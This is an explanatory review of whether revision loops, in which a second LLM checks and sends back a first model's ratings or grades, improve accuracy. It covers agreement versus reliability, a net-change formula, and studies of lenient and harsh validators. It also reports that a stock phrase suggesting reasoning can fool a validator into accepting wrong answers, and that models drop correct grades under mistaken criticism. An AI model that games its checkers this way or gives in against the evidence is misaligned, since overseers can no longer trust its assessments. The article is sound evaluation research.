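# Does revision by a second model make LLM assessments more accurate or only more alike?

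## What happens when a second model sends an assessment back?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a good deal of the work that graders, reviewers and research assistants used to do. They mark exam answers, sort emails into categories and rate the output of other models. In each case the model reads some material and writes an assessment (a rating, label, grade or verdict), usually with reasons. Some of these assessments are wrong, and having people reread them all would cancel most of the saving. A common remedy is to have a second model check the first model's assessment. If the second model produces objections, the first model receives them with its assessment and submits a new version. This repeats until there are no more objections or the permitted attempts run out.

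It is unclear whether sending an assessment back makes it more accurate. A model that changes its grade after criticism may have noticed a mistake or given in to a mistaken objection, and in either case the final record shows one grade that both models accept. Only a few experiments have studied models revising assessments. Many more have studied them revising solutions to maths problems, answers to exam questions or whole documents, and results about arithmetic apply only partly to grading, which depends heavily on how one interprets the rubric.

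### One loop, step by step

The assessor is the model that writes and revises the assessment, and the validator is the model that checks it. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined an assessor and a validator in a loop to mark short exam answers in science and biology.

The assessor receives the question, the student's answer, a marking rubric and a list of the points that earn marks. Before seeing any criticism, it writes a first-pass assessment consisting of a score and a rationale. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor gave a student credit for describing how messenger RNA leaves the cell nucleus, which the student had not done. The validator, which had been given the question, the answer and the first-pass assessment, pointed out the unearned credit, and the assessor wrote a second version. One return and one revision make a round. After each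 round, the validator checks the assessment again and either writes another criticism or outputs a marker that ends the exchange. The assessor's latest version then becomes the grade.

Li and colleagues set no limit on rounds and instead trained the validator to recognise when to stop. Other designers prefer a cap. In *KLEAR* (2026), a project that adapts test questions for evaluating LLMs in Korean, an auditing model marks each question against eleven criteria as pass, fail or uncertain. Unless the question passes all eleven, it goes back to the generating model with each unmet criterion and the reason for it, and that model gets one chance to fix the faults. Bulut and Walsh (2026), in *A Multi-Agent System for Feedback Quality Assurance*, ran a review loop over 841 pieces of written feedback to students. The system approved 99.0% of them within three iterations and passed the remaining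 1.0% to human reviewers. Neither project strictly revises assessments, since one works on test questions and the other on feedback, but both use the same kind of review loop as systems that do.

The 99.0% figure measures how often the checking models had no objections left, and figures like it are the easiest to get from a working pipeline. Measuring how often the output was right requires comparing it with a reference label, an answer that people or some other trusted procedure fixed independently of both models. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) makes the same distinction in a formal analysis of multi-call LLM systems. It treats whether an answer is correct and whether a judge calls it correct as different quantities, and it concludes that a change from the first to the second does not measure improvement.

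A second model can also overrule the first without sending anything back. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label about 3,000 emails from software projects, then had a second call to the same model reread each positive label with its rationale and either confirm or veto it. While writing the veto prompt, they found that when the rationale gave one good reason and one bad one, the checker tended to reject the label as soon as it found the bad one. They had to restate in the prompt that one error does not cancel a valid reason, and even then the model sometimes didn't follow the rule. Any validator that reads reasons as well as verdicts can make the same mistake. It can be right about a flaw in the reasoning and still send back a correct grade, which is a false return. Whether sending assessments back improves accuracy depends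 heavily on how common false returns are.

### Graders who read each other's reviews

Student work also provides an example of revision without a validator. *ProofPaths* (Hariri and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a system that grades written mathematical reasoning and separately interviews students about what they handed in. Three grading models receive the same student solution, assignment, reference solution and grading instructions. One assesses correctness, one the rigour of the reasoning, and one the risk of giving unearned credit. They work in parallel without seeing each other's reviews, and each returns an overall score, scores on individual criteria, written feedback and its confidence. In a second round, each grader reads the other two reviews and revises its own. The median of the three revised scores becomes the grade, and the review with that score supplies the feedback.

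In ProofPaths, no model accepts assessments or sends them back. Each grader criticises the others' assessments and has its own criticised, and the exchange stops after one revision whether or not the three graders agree. More importantly, every assessment is open to revision, including those that were correct the first time. A good validator accepts most correct assessments, so they don't go through a second attempt. Peer review of this kind has no such filter and depends on graders keeping their correct assessments when others criticise them.

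Taking the median of three scores offers some protection against one eccentric grader, who cannot move the result far. For scores of 80, 82 and 95 the grade is 82, and it stays 82 if the highest score rises to 100. But if a persuasive, mistaken review pulls a second grader towards its score, the median will lie within the range of those two scores, whatever the third grader gives.

Hariri and Chaudhary acknowledge that agreement among the revised scores "is not independent corroboration", even when the graders run on different models. They have not measured whether the revised grades are more accurate. In their nine tests, they fed scripted responses to the software that controls the exchange and confirmed that it handled sources, scores and errors as specified. By design, the software also accepted a review whose criterion scores contradicted its overall score.

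### Why agreement inside the loop is not reliability

In this section, accuracy means how close assessments are to the reference labels. Agreement is how closely two assessments of the same item match, for whatever reason. Reliability is agreement between independent assessments of the same item. Conformity is a change towards another party's view because that party expressed it, whether or not the view is right.

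The independence in the definition of reliability comes from content analysis, a branch of social science in which people sort texts into categories and must show that their choices weren't just personal whim. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require that the data come from observers "working independently of each other" under common instructions. If separate people, given only the instructions and the text, produce the same labels, then the labels probably reflect the text, and another team could produce them again. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the measures in a text-analysis program, Krippendorff says that coders must not communicate about the coding. If they discuss how to read the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, the result is "deceptively higher" agreement that no longer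 indicates whether anyone could replicate the data.

A loop with a validator is designed so that the assessor reads the validator's opinion before writing the final version. The exchange ends when the validator stops objecting.

An extreme case makes the point. Suppose an assessor gets 80% of yes/no labels right, the validator picks its own preferred label by tossing a coin, and the assessor always gives way. The two agree on about half the items at the start and on all of them at the end. Accuracy meanwhile falls from 80% to 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, the coefficient that Hayes and Krippendorff recommend, would notice nothing amiss. Its general form is

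α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

so it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever observed disagreement is zero, for whatever reason it got there.

In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), LLM coders discuss excerpts from qualitative data over several rounds, each taking the other's view into account, and the researchers calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, at every round. Once the discussion has started, a rising kappa tracks how far it has brought the coders together, so a reliability figure has to come from elsewhere. Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* gives the usual remedy, which is to set aside new items that nobody has reconciled and have the coders label them separately before any discussion.

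To test reliability in a pipeline of models, one can compare first-pass assessments that two models wrote without seeing each other's. ProofPaths keeps its graders' initial reviews, so this comparison is possible, although its three graders have different briefs and Krippendorff asks for identical instructions. One can also test the whole loop by running it twice on the same items, with no contact between the runs, and comparing the final grades. Agreement between the separate runs is evidence of reliability, unlike agreement between two models that have exchanged assessments within one run.

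Even genuine reliability does not establish accuracy. Two graders who misread a rubric in the same way will agree perfectly, so Krippendorff ranks evidence of replicability below evidence of accuracy. Content analysts settle for replicability because they rarely have a trusted standard to compare against, and most people who deploy LLM graders have the same problem.

Conformity is harder to identify, since a model may change its mind for reasons unrelated to what it has just read. To separate the causes, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice exam questions independently, then tested each copy on the questions where they disagreed under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only which answers the others chose, and seeing their full reasoning. Of 5,200 pairings of a copy with a question, 3,277 were stable when the copy reconsidered alone.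 The paper counts strict conformity only among those, because a copy might well have changed its answer in the rest without seeing the others' responses. By the same logic, a grader that revises after criticism has shown conformity only if it would have kept its grade without the criticism.

Conformity can make assessments more accurate. If an assessor blindly accepts a correct objection, its grade becomes correct and measured accuracy rises, but the improvement is due entirely to the validator. The net effect on accuracy depends on how often the validator is right and how the assessor responds.

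### What one round does to accuracy

Start with a batch of assessments, each either right or wrong against its reference label, and let *p* be the share that is right on the first pass. The validator returns a share *r* of the wrong ones, and the assessor repairs a share *g* of those, turning a wrong assessment into a right one. As a fraction of the whole batch, the round therefore gains (1 − *p*)·*r*·*g*. The validator also returns a share *f* of the right ones, the false returns, and the assessor damages a share *d* of those, turning right into wrong. That costs *p*·*f*·*d*. Accepted assessments stay as they were, so the net change in accuracy is

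Δ = (1 − *p*)·*r*·*g* − *p*·*f*·*d*.

This identity follows from counting alone and requires no assumptions about how models behave. Reitich derives the same identity for any operation that a model performs on an existing output, using one overall correction rate and one overall corruption rate. In a loop where only returned items can change, these rates are *r*·*g* and *f*·*d*. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, also derives it for models that review their own answers to problems. The two rates have other names too, such as the beneficial and harmful revision rates in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a study of models that answer questions under pressure from peers.

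In a hypothetical set of 1,000 assessments with *p* = 0.8, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The validator returns half of the wrong ones (*r* = 0.5) and a tenth of the right ones (*f* = 0.1), which is 100 wrong and 80 right. The assessor corrects 40% of the returned wrong assessments and makes half of the returned right ones wrong. That is 40 changes in each direction, so accuracy stays at 80%.

The validator accepted 820 assessments on the first pass. If it now accepts all 180 revisions, the acceptance rate in the pipeline's log rises from 82% to 100% with no gain in accuracy. Of the 820 assessments it accepted at once, 720 (88%) were right, compared with only 80 (44%) of the 180 it returned. Revision leaves that second figure at 44% but mixes the two groups, so a reader of the final grades can no longer tell which ones to distrust. In this example, it would have been more useful to give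 a human marker a list of the returned assessments.

The damage rate of one half can exceed the repair rate even if the assessor changes right and wrong labels equally often. Let uptake be how often the assessor changes its output in response to criticism, and suppose it is one half for right and wrong labels alike. Every change to a right label is damage, so *d* = 0.5. A change to a wrong label helps only if the new label is right, and if that happens four times in five, *g* = 0.4. Changing a wrong label always corrects it when there are only two possible labels, but with more, the new label may also be wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a study of models revising answers to four-option questions, notes that a model that drops its first answer and guesses among the rest will be right 33.3% of the time. On a five-point grading scale, the assessor has even more wrong labels to choose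 from.

The table shows the net change in correct assessments per 1,000 for three levels of first-pass accuracy, as false returns vary and *r*, *g* and *d* stay fixed.

| Right assessments falsely returned (*f*) | 60% right at first | 80% right at first | 95% right at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +80 | +40 | +10 |
| 5% | +65 | +20 | −14 |
| 10% | +50 | 0 | −38 |
| 20% | +20 | −40 | −85 |

A validator that wrongly returns one in ten correct assessments helps a middling assessor a lot but does real harm to a strong one, which has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. The break-even false-return rate is 10% for an assessor with 80% accuracy and about 2% for one with 95% accuracy. Better repair raises this limit only up to a point. Reitich calculates that, from a starting accuracy of 95%, even a perfect correction rate can't make up for a corruption rate above one in nineteen.

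Zhang measured a case of this kind. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, answered 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages and then reviewed its answers. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong. But 2,921 answers had been right at the start, so it lost 159 right answers and gained 122, and accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. The rates are weak evidence about graders, because no second model took part and the outputs were answers to questions, but the same arithmetic would apply to a batch of grades.

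Reitich discusses a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school maths problems. After it reconsidered its answers, 183 were right. In another version, the researchers eliminated false returns by using the answer key to hold back every correct solution. GPT-4 revised only the wrong ones, and 195 were right. A real validator has no answer key, and its returns fall between those two arrangements.

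Demanding rubrics cause more good work to be sent back. Suppose a validator checks eleven criteria, wrongly faults each one 2% of the time, and makes those mistakes independently. If all eleven must pass, it will return about 20% of flawless work. The bottom row of the table shows this case.

The formula treats assessments as right or wrong, which suits labels and verdicts better than ratings. For a score out of ten, one would compare the average distance from the reference score before and after revision, and a change from two points off to one would count as a partial repair. The rates can also change with the models and assessments involved. Reitich had one small model re-solve 500 arithmetic problems after showing it another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 repaired 32 answers and damaged 114 when shown Mistral's solutions, while Mistral repaired 263 and damaged 10 when shown Llama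 3.2's. A second round of revision starts with different assessments, so the first round's rates may not hold.

The loop's own records show how many assessments the validator sent back, but not what share of the wrong ones and what share of the right ones it returned. Very different validators can send back the same number, 180 in the example. With the same assessor, a validator that returns 90% of the wrong assessments and none of the right ones raises accuracy from 80% to 87.2%, while one that returns 10% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones lowers it to 72.8%. Distinguishing between the two requires checking each assessment against a reference label before and after revision.

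## Does the validator send back the right assessments?

The net-change formula uses two rates for the validator: the share of wrong assessments it returns (*r*) and the share of right ones it returns (*f*). Most researchers who have measured these rates had models accept or reject finished work, with no revision afterwards. The work included code, maths solutions, grammar labels and feedback on student programs. Some validators accept nearly everything, others reject most of what is correct, and the same model can be too lenient or too strict depending on the task and the prompt.

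### Validators that accept too much

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then classified every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and their labels served as the reference. Such feedback is similar to an assessment because it gives a verdict on a student's work with a reason, so the result should carry over to grading fairly well.

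Most of the validators accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but caught at most 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any model, but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest. More than a quarter of the invalid pieces of feedback got past all 14 validators.

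A validator with this bias can still look accurate, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, 925 would be valid and 75 invalid. A validator that accepts 96% of the valid pieces and rejects 25% of the invalid ones gets 888 + 19 = 907 verdicts right, or 90.7%. A program that accepted everything would score 92.5%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the two rates instead, which gives this validator 60.5% and the program 50%.

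In a loop, this validator would return 56 of the 1,000 pieces, and 37 of them would be valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher balanced accuracy, 68.7%, but would return 190 pieces, about 150 of them valid. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the assessor repairs 40% of the invalid pieces it gets back and damages half of the valid ones. The first validator's loop would then end with 11 fewer valid pieces per 1,000, and Gemini's with 59 fewer, even though Gemini catches about twice as many errors. The rarer errors are, the larger the share of returned pieces that are valid. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations for fabricated entries, calculates that if 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

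Jain and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was voting. A majority vote among the 14 validators caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, so the researchers instead counted a piece of feedback as invalid if at least four validators called it invalid. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, but choosing four as the threshold required human labels.

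The second remedy corrects the overall figure. If a share *q* of the feedback is valid, and a validator accepts a share *a* of valid pieces and catches a share *c* of invalid ones, then

share accepted = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·(1 − *c*).

If *a* and *c* are known from labelled data, one can solve for *q*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two rates to correct the score from a single judge. With only one validator, a small error in the share accepted can produce a large error in *q*. At 96% and 25%, solving for *q* means dividing by 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, so an error of one percentage point becomes an error of almost five. Jain and colleagues fitted all 14 validators together and, using human labels for five models, estimated the share of a sixth model's feedback that was valid to within 1.2 percentage points. A developer can use this estimate to judge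 the quality of a batch, but it doesn't identify the invalid pieces, so a loop cannot use it to decide what to return.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested validators on labels set by people rather than a model. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one labelled acceptable and the other not. The validator has to find pairs whose label native speakers don't support. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs (5.5%) no more than half chose the sentence labelled acceptable.

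Three recent LLMs chose the more natural sentence in each pair, and their majority vote served as a panel. The panel agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Here too, however, accepting every label would have produced agreement of about 94.5%. The panel caught only 11% of the unsupported labels (its recall), compared with 47% for a single human judge. There were only 19 such labels, so each one changes recall by about five percentage points, and some may reflect dialect rather than error. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the gap in recall was smaller, with 39% for the panel and 50% for a single human judge.

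Tang and Qu also showed the models the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it, which is closer to what a validator does in a loop. Recall on the English pairs rose to between 0.28 and 0.40, but false alarms also increased. The best of these validators did about as well as one human judge when both misses and false alarms were taken into account.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's false alarms fell disproportionately on items where other language models also depart from human judgement. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller open models on the pairs whose labels people supported. These models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that Gemini had flagged than on those it had accepted. If the same happens in a revision loop, false returns will concentrate on the assessments that the assessor is most easily persuaded to change, although Tang and Qu did not test revision.

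### Validators that reject correct work

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite failure. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met its written requirement, without letting the models run the code. In one prompt they asked only for a yes or no. In a second they also asked for an explanation, and in a third they also asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

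On the largest set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and 87.9% when it had to propose a fix too. Over the same three prompts, the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 3.7% to zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejection rate for correct programs rose only from 34.7% to 39.6%, while Mistral Small became more lenient when it had to explain and harsher when it had to propose a fix. But all five models rejected more correct programs under the third prompt than under the first. This matters for loops because the validator has to explain its objection, and often suggest a change, to give the assessor something to work with.

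Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half (48.2%) alleged a mistake in the program's logic, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% alleged a mistake at a boundary value, and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style were rare. Invented requirements seem the most likely of these errors to recur in grading, where a validator can easily require something that the rubric doesn't.

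To reduce false rejections, they ran the original program and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests, and overruled the rejection if the original passed. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on one set of tasks and from 69.0% to 28.9% on another. Grades can't be checked by running tests, but *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a filter that needs no tests when in use. One model lists possible errors in a solution, and a second decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution only if the second model confirms at least one error. The same filter might have helped in the email-labelling project, where the checker tended to veto a correct label as soon as it found one bad reason.

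### What makes a validator lenient or harsh

GPT-4o served as a validator in both projects. In Jain and colleagues' tests, it accepted at least 83.8% of valid feedback, as did every other validator, but in Jin and Chen's experiment it rejected between 26% and 88% of correct programs, depending on the tasks and the prompt. Asking for an explanation can't account for the whole difference, because Jain and colleagues also asked for an analysis of each piece of feedback before the verdict. However, their prompt presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's work and included a worked example in which the feedback was valid, which may have encouraged the validators to accept it.

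A validator that becomes more lenient may have raised its threshold for objecting, so that it sends back fewer assessments, both right and wrong. Or it may have become better at telling them apart, so that it sends back fewer right assessments without a matching drop in the wrong ones it catches. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*. They gave three open models maths solutions that people had confirmed as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. The models' false-alarm rates were 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1%.

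Mazaheri and Mazaheri then placed a finished exchange before the task, in which the same model had checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it. Compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, this lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points for every model and prompt wording. Detection of wrong solutions also fell slightly, and they found no reliable improvement in telling right solutions from wrong ones. The models had mostly become less likely to object. That was useful here, because 41 of the 50 false alarms that Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked by hand were plainly mistaken. In one, the model accepted a multiplication as correct and then objected to its units.

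A validator that works through a batch in one long conversation could therefore send back fewer and fewer assessments even if the quality of the work stayed the same. The finding may not hold for every model, since Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two that did not respond to changes in framing, and in one of those the effect was reversed. Allowing the models to reason before answering made a larger difference, cutting false alarms from 18.5% to 6.3% in one model and from 23.2% to 5.9% in another.

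Instructions can also help a validator catch more errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning papers and had two open models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with a one-sentence instruction to verify claims. Alharbi counted only the planted errors, so false alarms may have risen too.

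How well a validator works also depends on how similar it is to the author. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve and check problems in maths, logic and factual knowledge. The more a validator's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong ones. Checking helped most when the validator came from a different model family, and it helped more in maths and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Grading is probably more like factual recall, because it is hard to check a grade without marking the answer again.

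A validator from a different model family is not necessarily a better one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model and planted with 150 errors. GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than the same Claude model in a fresh session, and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better. Song could not fully verify the records of the Claude reviews, which weakens the comparison.

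The surface form of an answer can also mislead a validator. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on validators, reports that a single symbol or a stock phrase suggesting reasoning raised Llama-3-70B's average acceptance rate for wrong answers to 80.6%. With the same tricks, the rate for OpenAI's o1 was only 6.0%. The review concludes that model-based validators tend to accept answers, but it also cites one that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. *OSReward* (2026) reports a similar tendency in models that judge whether a software agent has completed a task on a computer. Their wrong acceptances outnumbered their wrong rejections by three to one. A few stricter models caught more failures but also rejected more successes, and even their most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task.

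### What becomes of each return

Catching errors helps only if the revision fixes them. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened to every returned solution in a set of 100 olympiad maths problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three validators then each checked all 100 solutions without seeing the reference answers: the solver itself; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-tier model from another family; and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a validator returned a solution, the solver saw the criticism and revised the solution once.

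The table sorts the returns by outcome. A miscorrection replaces one wrong answer with another.

| Validator | Returned | Repair | Miscorrection | Wrong, no change | Damage | Right, no change | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver itself | 59 | 9 | 23 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 58% |
| Mid-tier, other family | 28 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 64% |
| Weakest | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The mid-tier validator raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.0005). Self-review raised it by six points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.146). The difference between the two final accuracies could also be due to chance (p = 0.238), so the experiment does not establish that the mid-tier validator led to more correct answers than self-review.

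The validators did differ clearly in which answers they returned. Self-review caught 85% of the wrong answers, more than either of the others, but it also returned 35% of the right ones. The mid-tier validator caught 56% and returned only one right answer out of 52. When it objected, it was right 27 times out of 28, compared with 41 times out of 59 for self-review. These counts supply every term of the net-change formula:

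| Validator | Wrong answers returned (*r*) | Of those, repaired (*g*) | Right answers returned (*f*) | Of those, damaged (*d*) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver itself | 41 of 48 | 9 of 41 | 18 of 52 | 3 of 18 | 9 − 3 = +6 |
| Mid-tier, other family | 27 of 48 | 12 of 27 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 1 | 12 − 0 = +12 |
| Weakest | 2 of 48 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 52 | none returned | 0 |

Self-review damaged only three answers, largely because the solver kept its correct answer despite the validator's criticism in 15 of the 18 false returns. In the other three, it changed its answer to a wrong one. In one of these, the validator objected to a correct count of 17 circles by citing an irrelevant theorem, and the solver changed its answer to 7.

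If the solver had damaged nine of the 18, the gain from self-review would have disappeared. If it had damaged all 18, with everything else the same, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. A more compliant solver might also have repaired some of the nine wrong answers that it left alone. Tanveer observed nine repairs in 32 changes to wrong answers. At that rate, changing all nine would have added only two or three correct answers.

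After self-review, the solver changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers sent back to it (78%) but only three of the 18 right ones (17%). It may have kept the other right answers because it recognised bad criticism, or because it solved the problem again and reached the same number. Either way, the low damage rate reflects the solver's behaviour, and the same validator could do much more harm to an assessor that readily changes its answers when criticised.

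Wrong answers often stayed wrong even when the validator sent them back. Of the 27 wrong answers that the mid-tier validator returned, 15 were still wrong after revision. With self-review, 32 of 41 were still wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports failure rates of 53% to 94% after models had flagged an error, in experiments on debate and self-correction with maths and science questions.

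Tanveer concludes that developers should value a validator's precision, meaning how often its objections are right, above the number of errors it finds. But correct objections don't help if the solver ignores them. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang (2026) compared a dedicated reviewer with a group discussion on maths problems. The reviewer's warnings were right 86.1% of the time, against 64.4% for the discussion's. However, the reviewer's correct criticism was much less likely to change the next answer, and the discussion was more accurate.

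The weakest validator changed none of the 100 final answers but doubled the number of tokens used, the units of text that models process. It accepted wrong solutions with fluent praise, including one that gave 6 where the reference answer was 133. The other two used similar numbers of tokens for each additional correct answer, about 24,000 for the mid-tier validator and 26,000 for self-review.

The harshness of self-review here conflicts with other findings. Lu and colleagues found that models checking their own solutions tend to accept wrong ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking their own answers to questions about medical images also erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. Tanveer's validators saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions, and a model may object that steps are missing when they are in the part it cannot see. That cannot be the full explanation,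 since the mid-tier validator received the same shortened text and almost never objected to a right answer.

Tanveer shortened the input because a provider's rate limit had been cutting off the mid-tier validator's reviews. After the change, 16% of its reviews were still unusable and counted as acceptances, so Tanveer points out that its true detection rate may be higher than 56%. By the same reasoning, its true false-return rate may be higher than 2%. The weakest validator had produced mostly empty text when given the full input, and the shortening affected it too, so its failure may depend on the prompt.

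The experiment covers one solver, one revision per return and 100 problems, and the damage rates are based on 18 false returns in one condition and one in another. It used only one validator of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of ability from that of model family. The title attributes the result to the reviewer's capability, but the mid-tier model may have done well because it came from a different family and made different mistakes. Numerical answers also differ from grades, because the solver could check a mistaken objection by redoing the calculation. An assessor that reads "this score is too generous" has only the rubric and its own judgement to check it against, and may find it harder to keep a correct grade.

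## Do ratings and labels become more accurate after revision?

Few researchers have compared ratings or labels with reference labels both before and after a revision, and their results conflict. Accuracy fell when models revised film ratings and when pairs of models negotiated essay scores. A second look at labels for emails and tutoring chats brought them closer to the reference labels. The experiments differ in what the reviser saw, what it was allowed to change and which model made the final decision.

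### Film ratings before and after a second look

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues gave 908 IMDb film reviews to five LLMs and to non-expert human raters. On the first pass, each rater rated how positive a review was from 1 to 10 and explained the rating in a sentence or two. On the second pass, the rater read the review again alongside an earlier rating and its explanation, then kept that rating or replaced it. In self-revision, raters saw their own earlier rating. In peer revision, people saw another person's rating and models saw another model's. In cross-agent revision, people saw a model's rating and models saw a person's.

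The dataset includes a reference rating for each review. Tao and colleagues measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference from that rating, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

| Rater | Squared error, first pass | Squared error, second pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 | 1.855 | +5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 | 1.937 | +8% |
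| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 | 2.242 | +11% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 | 2.021 | +15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 | 2.058 | +29% |
| Human average | 2.431 | 1.997 | −18% |
| Three best human raters | 1.602 | 1.205 | −25% |

All five models became less accurate after revision, while the human raters improved. The average human rater had more room to improve, having started out less accurate than every model, and was still less accurate than Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 after revising. But the three best human raters started out as accurate as Claude and cut their error by a quarter, so Claude's initial accuracy does not explain its decline.

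Answering twice does not explain the loss of accuracy either. Tao and colleagues ran the experiment ten times and compared revised ratings with fresh ones, for which the model read the review again without seeing its earlier answer. Claude's error was 1.592 when it started afresh and 2.048 when it revised. The other four models also did significantly worse when they revised, so the added error came from the earlier rating or from the instructions that accompanied it.

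Those instructions described the rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, adding that agreement was not required. Tao and colleagues also tested a neutral prompt, which told models to revise only if they found a specific error. The models then changed far fewer ratings, and accuracy still fell, but by less. The original instructions therefore caused part of the decline by encouraging disagreement. Returning an assessment after validation may carry the same risk, since it also implies that something should change.

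The models were also poor at choosing which ratings to change. Depending on the model, they were 0.9 to 1.6 times as likely to revise a wrong rating as a right one. On multiple-choice questions, the same models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one.

Tao and colleagues explain the results by saying that a model that rereads its own answer learns nothing new about the correct one, so it has no basis for improving it. This explains why self-revision brought no gains, but not why accuracy fell. It also doesn't cover peer revision, where another rater's opinion adds information.

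They suggest that the fall happens because models drift towards their default ratings. A model that usually gives scores in a narrow band might pull a well-judged 10 back towards that band. Their direct evidence of drift comes from the multiple-choice questions. They converted each model's reasoning into a numerical representation of its meaning, and found that revised reasoning was closer to the average of the model's fresh answers to the same question. Human reasoning moved slightly the other way.

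Drift of that kind would not make film ratings less accurate. If a model moved each rating part of the way towards the average of its own fresh ratings of the same review, its squared error would on average fall or stay the same, because averaging removes random variation. Any drift that made the ratings less accurate must have been towards something less closely tied to the review, such as a score the model habitually gives. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms, including anchoring on the earlier text, could also fit the data.

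In the cross-agent tests, models nearly always did more harm than good when they revised each other's film ratings, but they mostly improved the ratings that people had written. People's first ratings were less accurate, so even an indiscriminate pull towards the model's own view reduced the error. People did at least as much good as harm when they revised ratings from almost every source, including models that were more accurate than they were.

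These revisers saw a rating and the reasons for it, but no criticism from a validator. They reconsidered every rating, whether or not anyone had found fault with it. The experiment is therefore direct evidence about reopening ratings and about systems in which graders read each other's work, but only indirect evidence about a loop in which a validator returns selected assessments with objections.

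Tao and colleagues came closer to testing a validator, using multiple-choice items. Each model saw a maths question and a chosen answer, and had to pick which of four rationales led to that answer. They then told the model only whether its first choice was right or wrong, which amounts to a validator that never makes a mistake and never gives a reason.

Models told they were right kept their answer at least 97% of the time. When told they were wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer in 41.3% of cases, Claude in 37.2% and GPT-4o in 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama did so in only about 17%, half the rate expected from guessing among the remaining options. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.5% because it corrected a third of its wrong answers and kept almost all its right ones. Perfectly accurate feedback without reasons thus protected right answers but left most wrong ones uncorrected.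 A grader told only that its score is wrong would have a similar problem.

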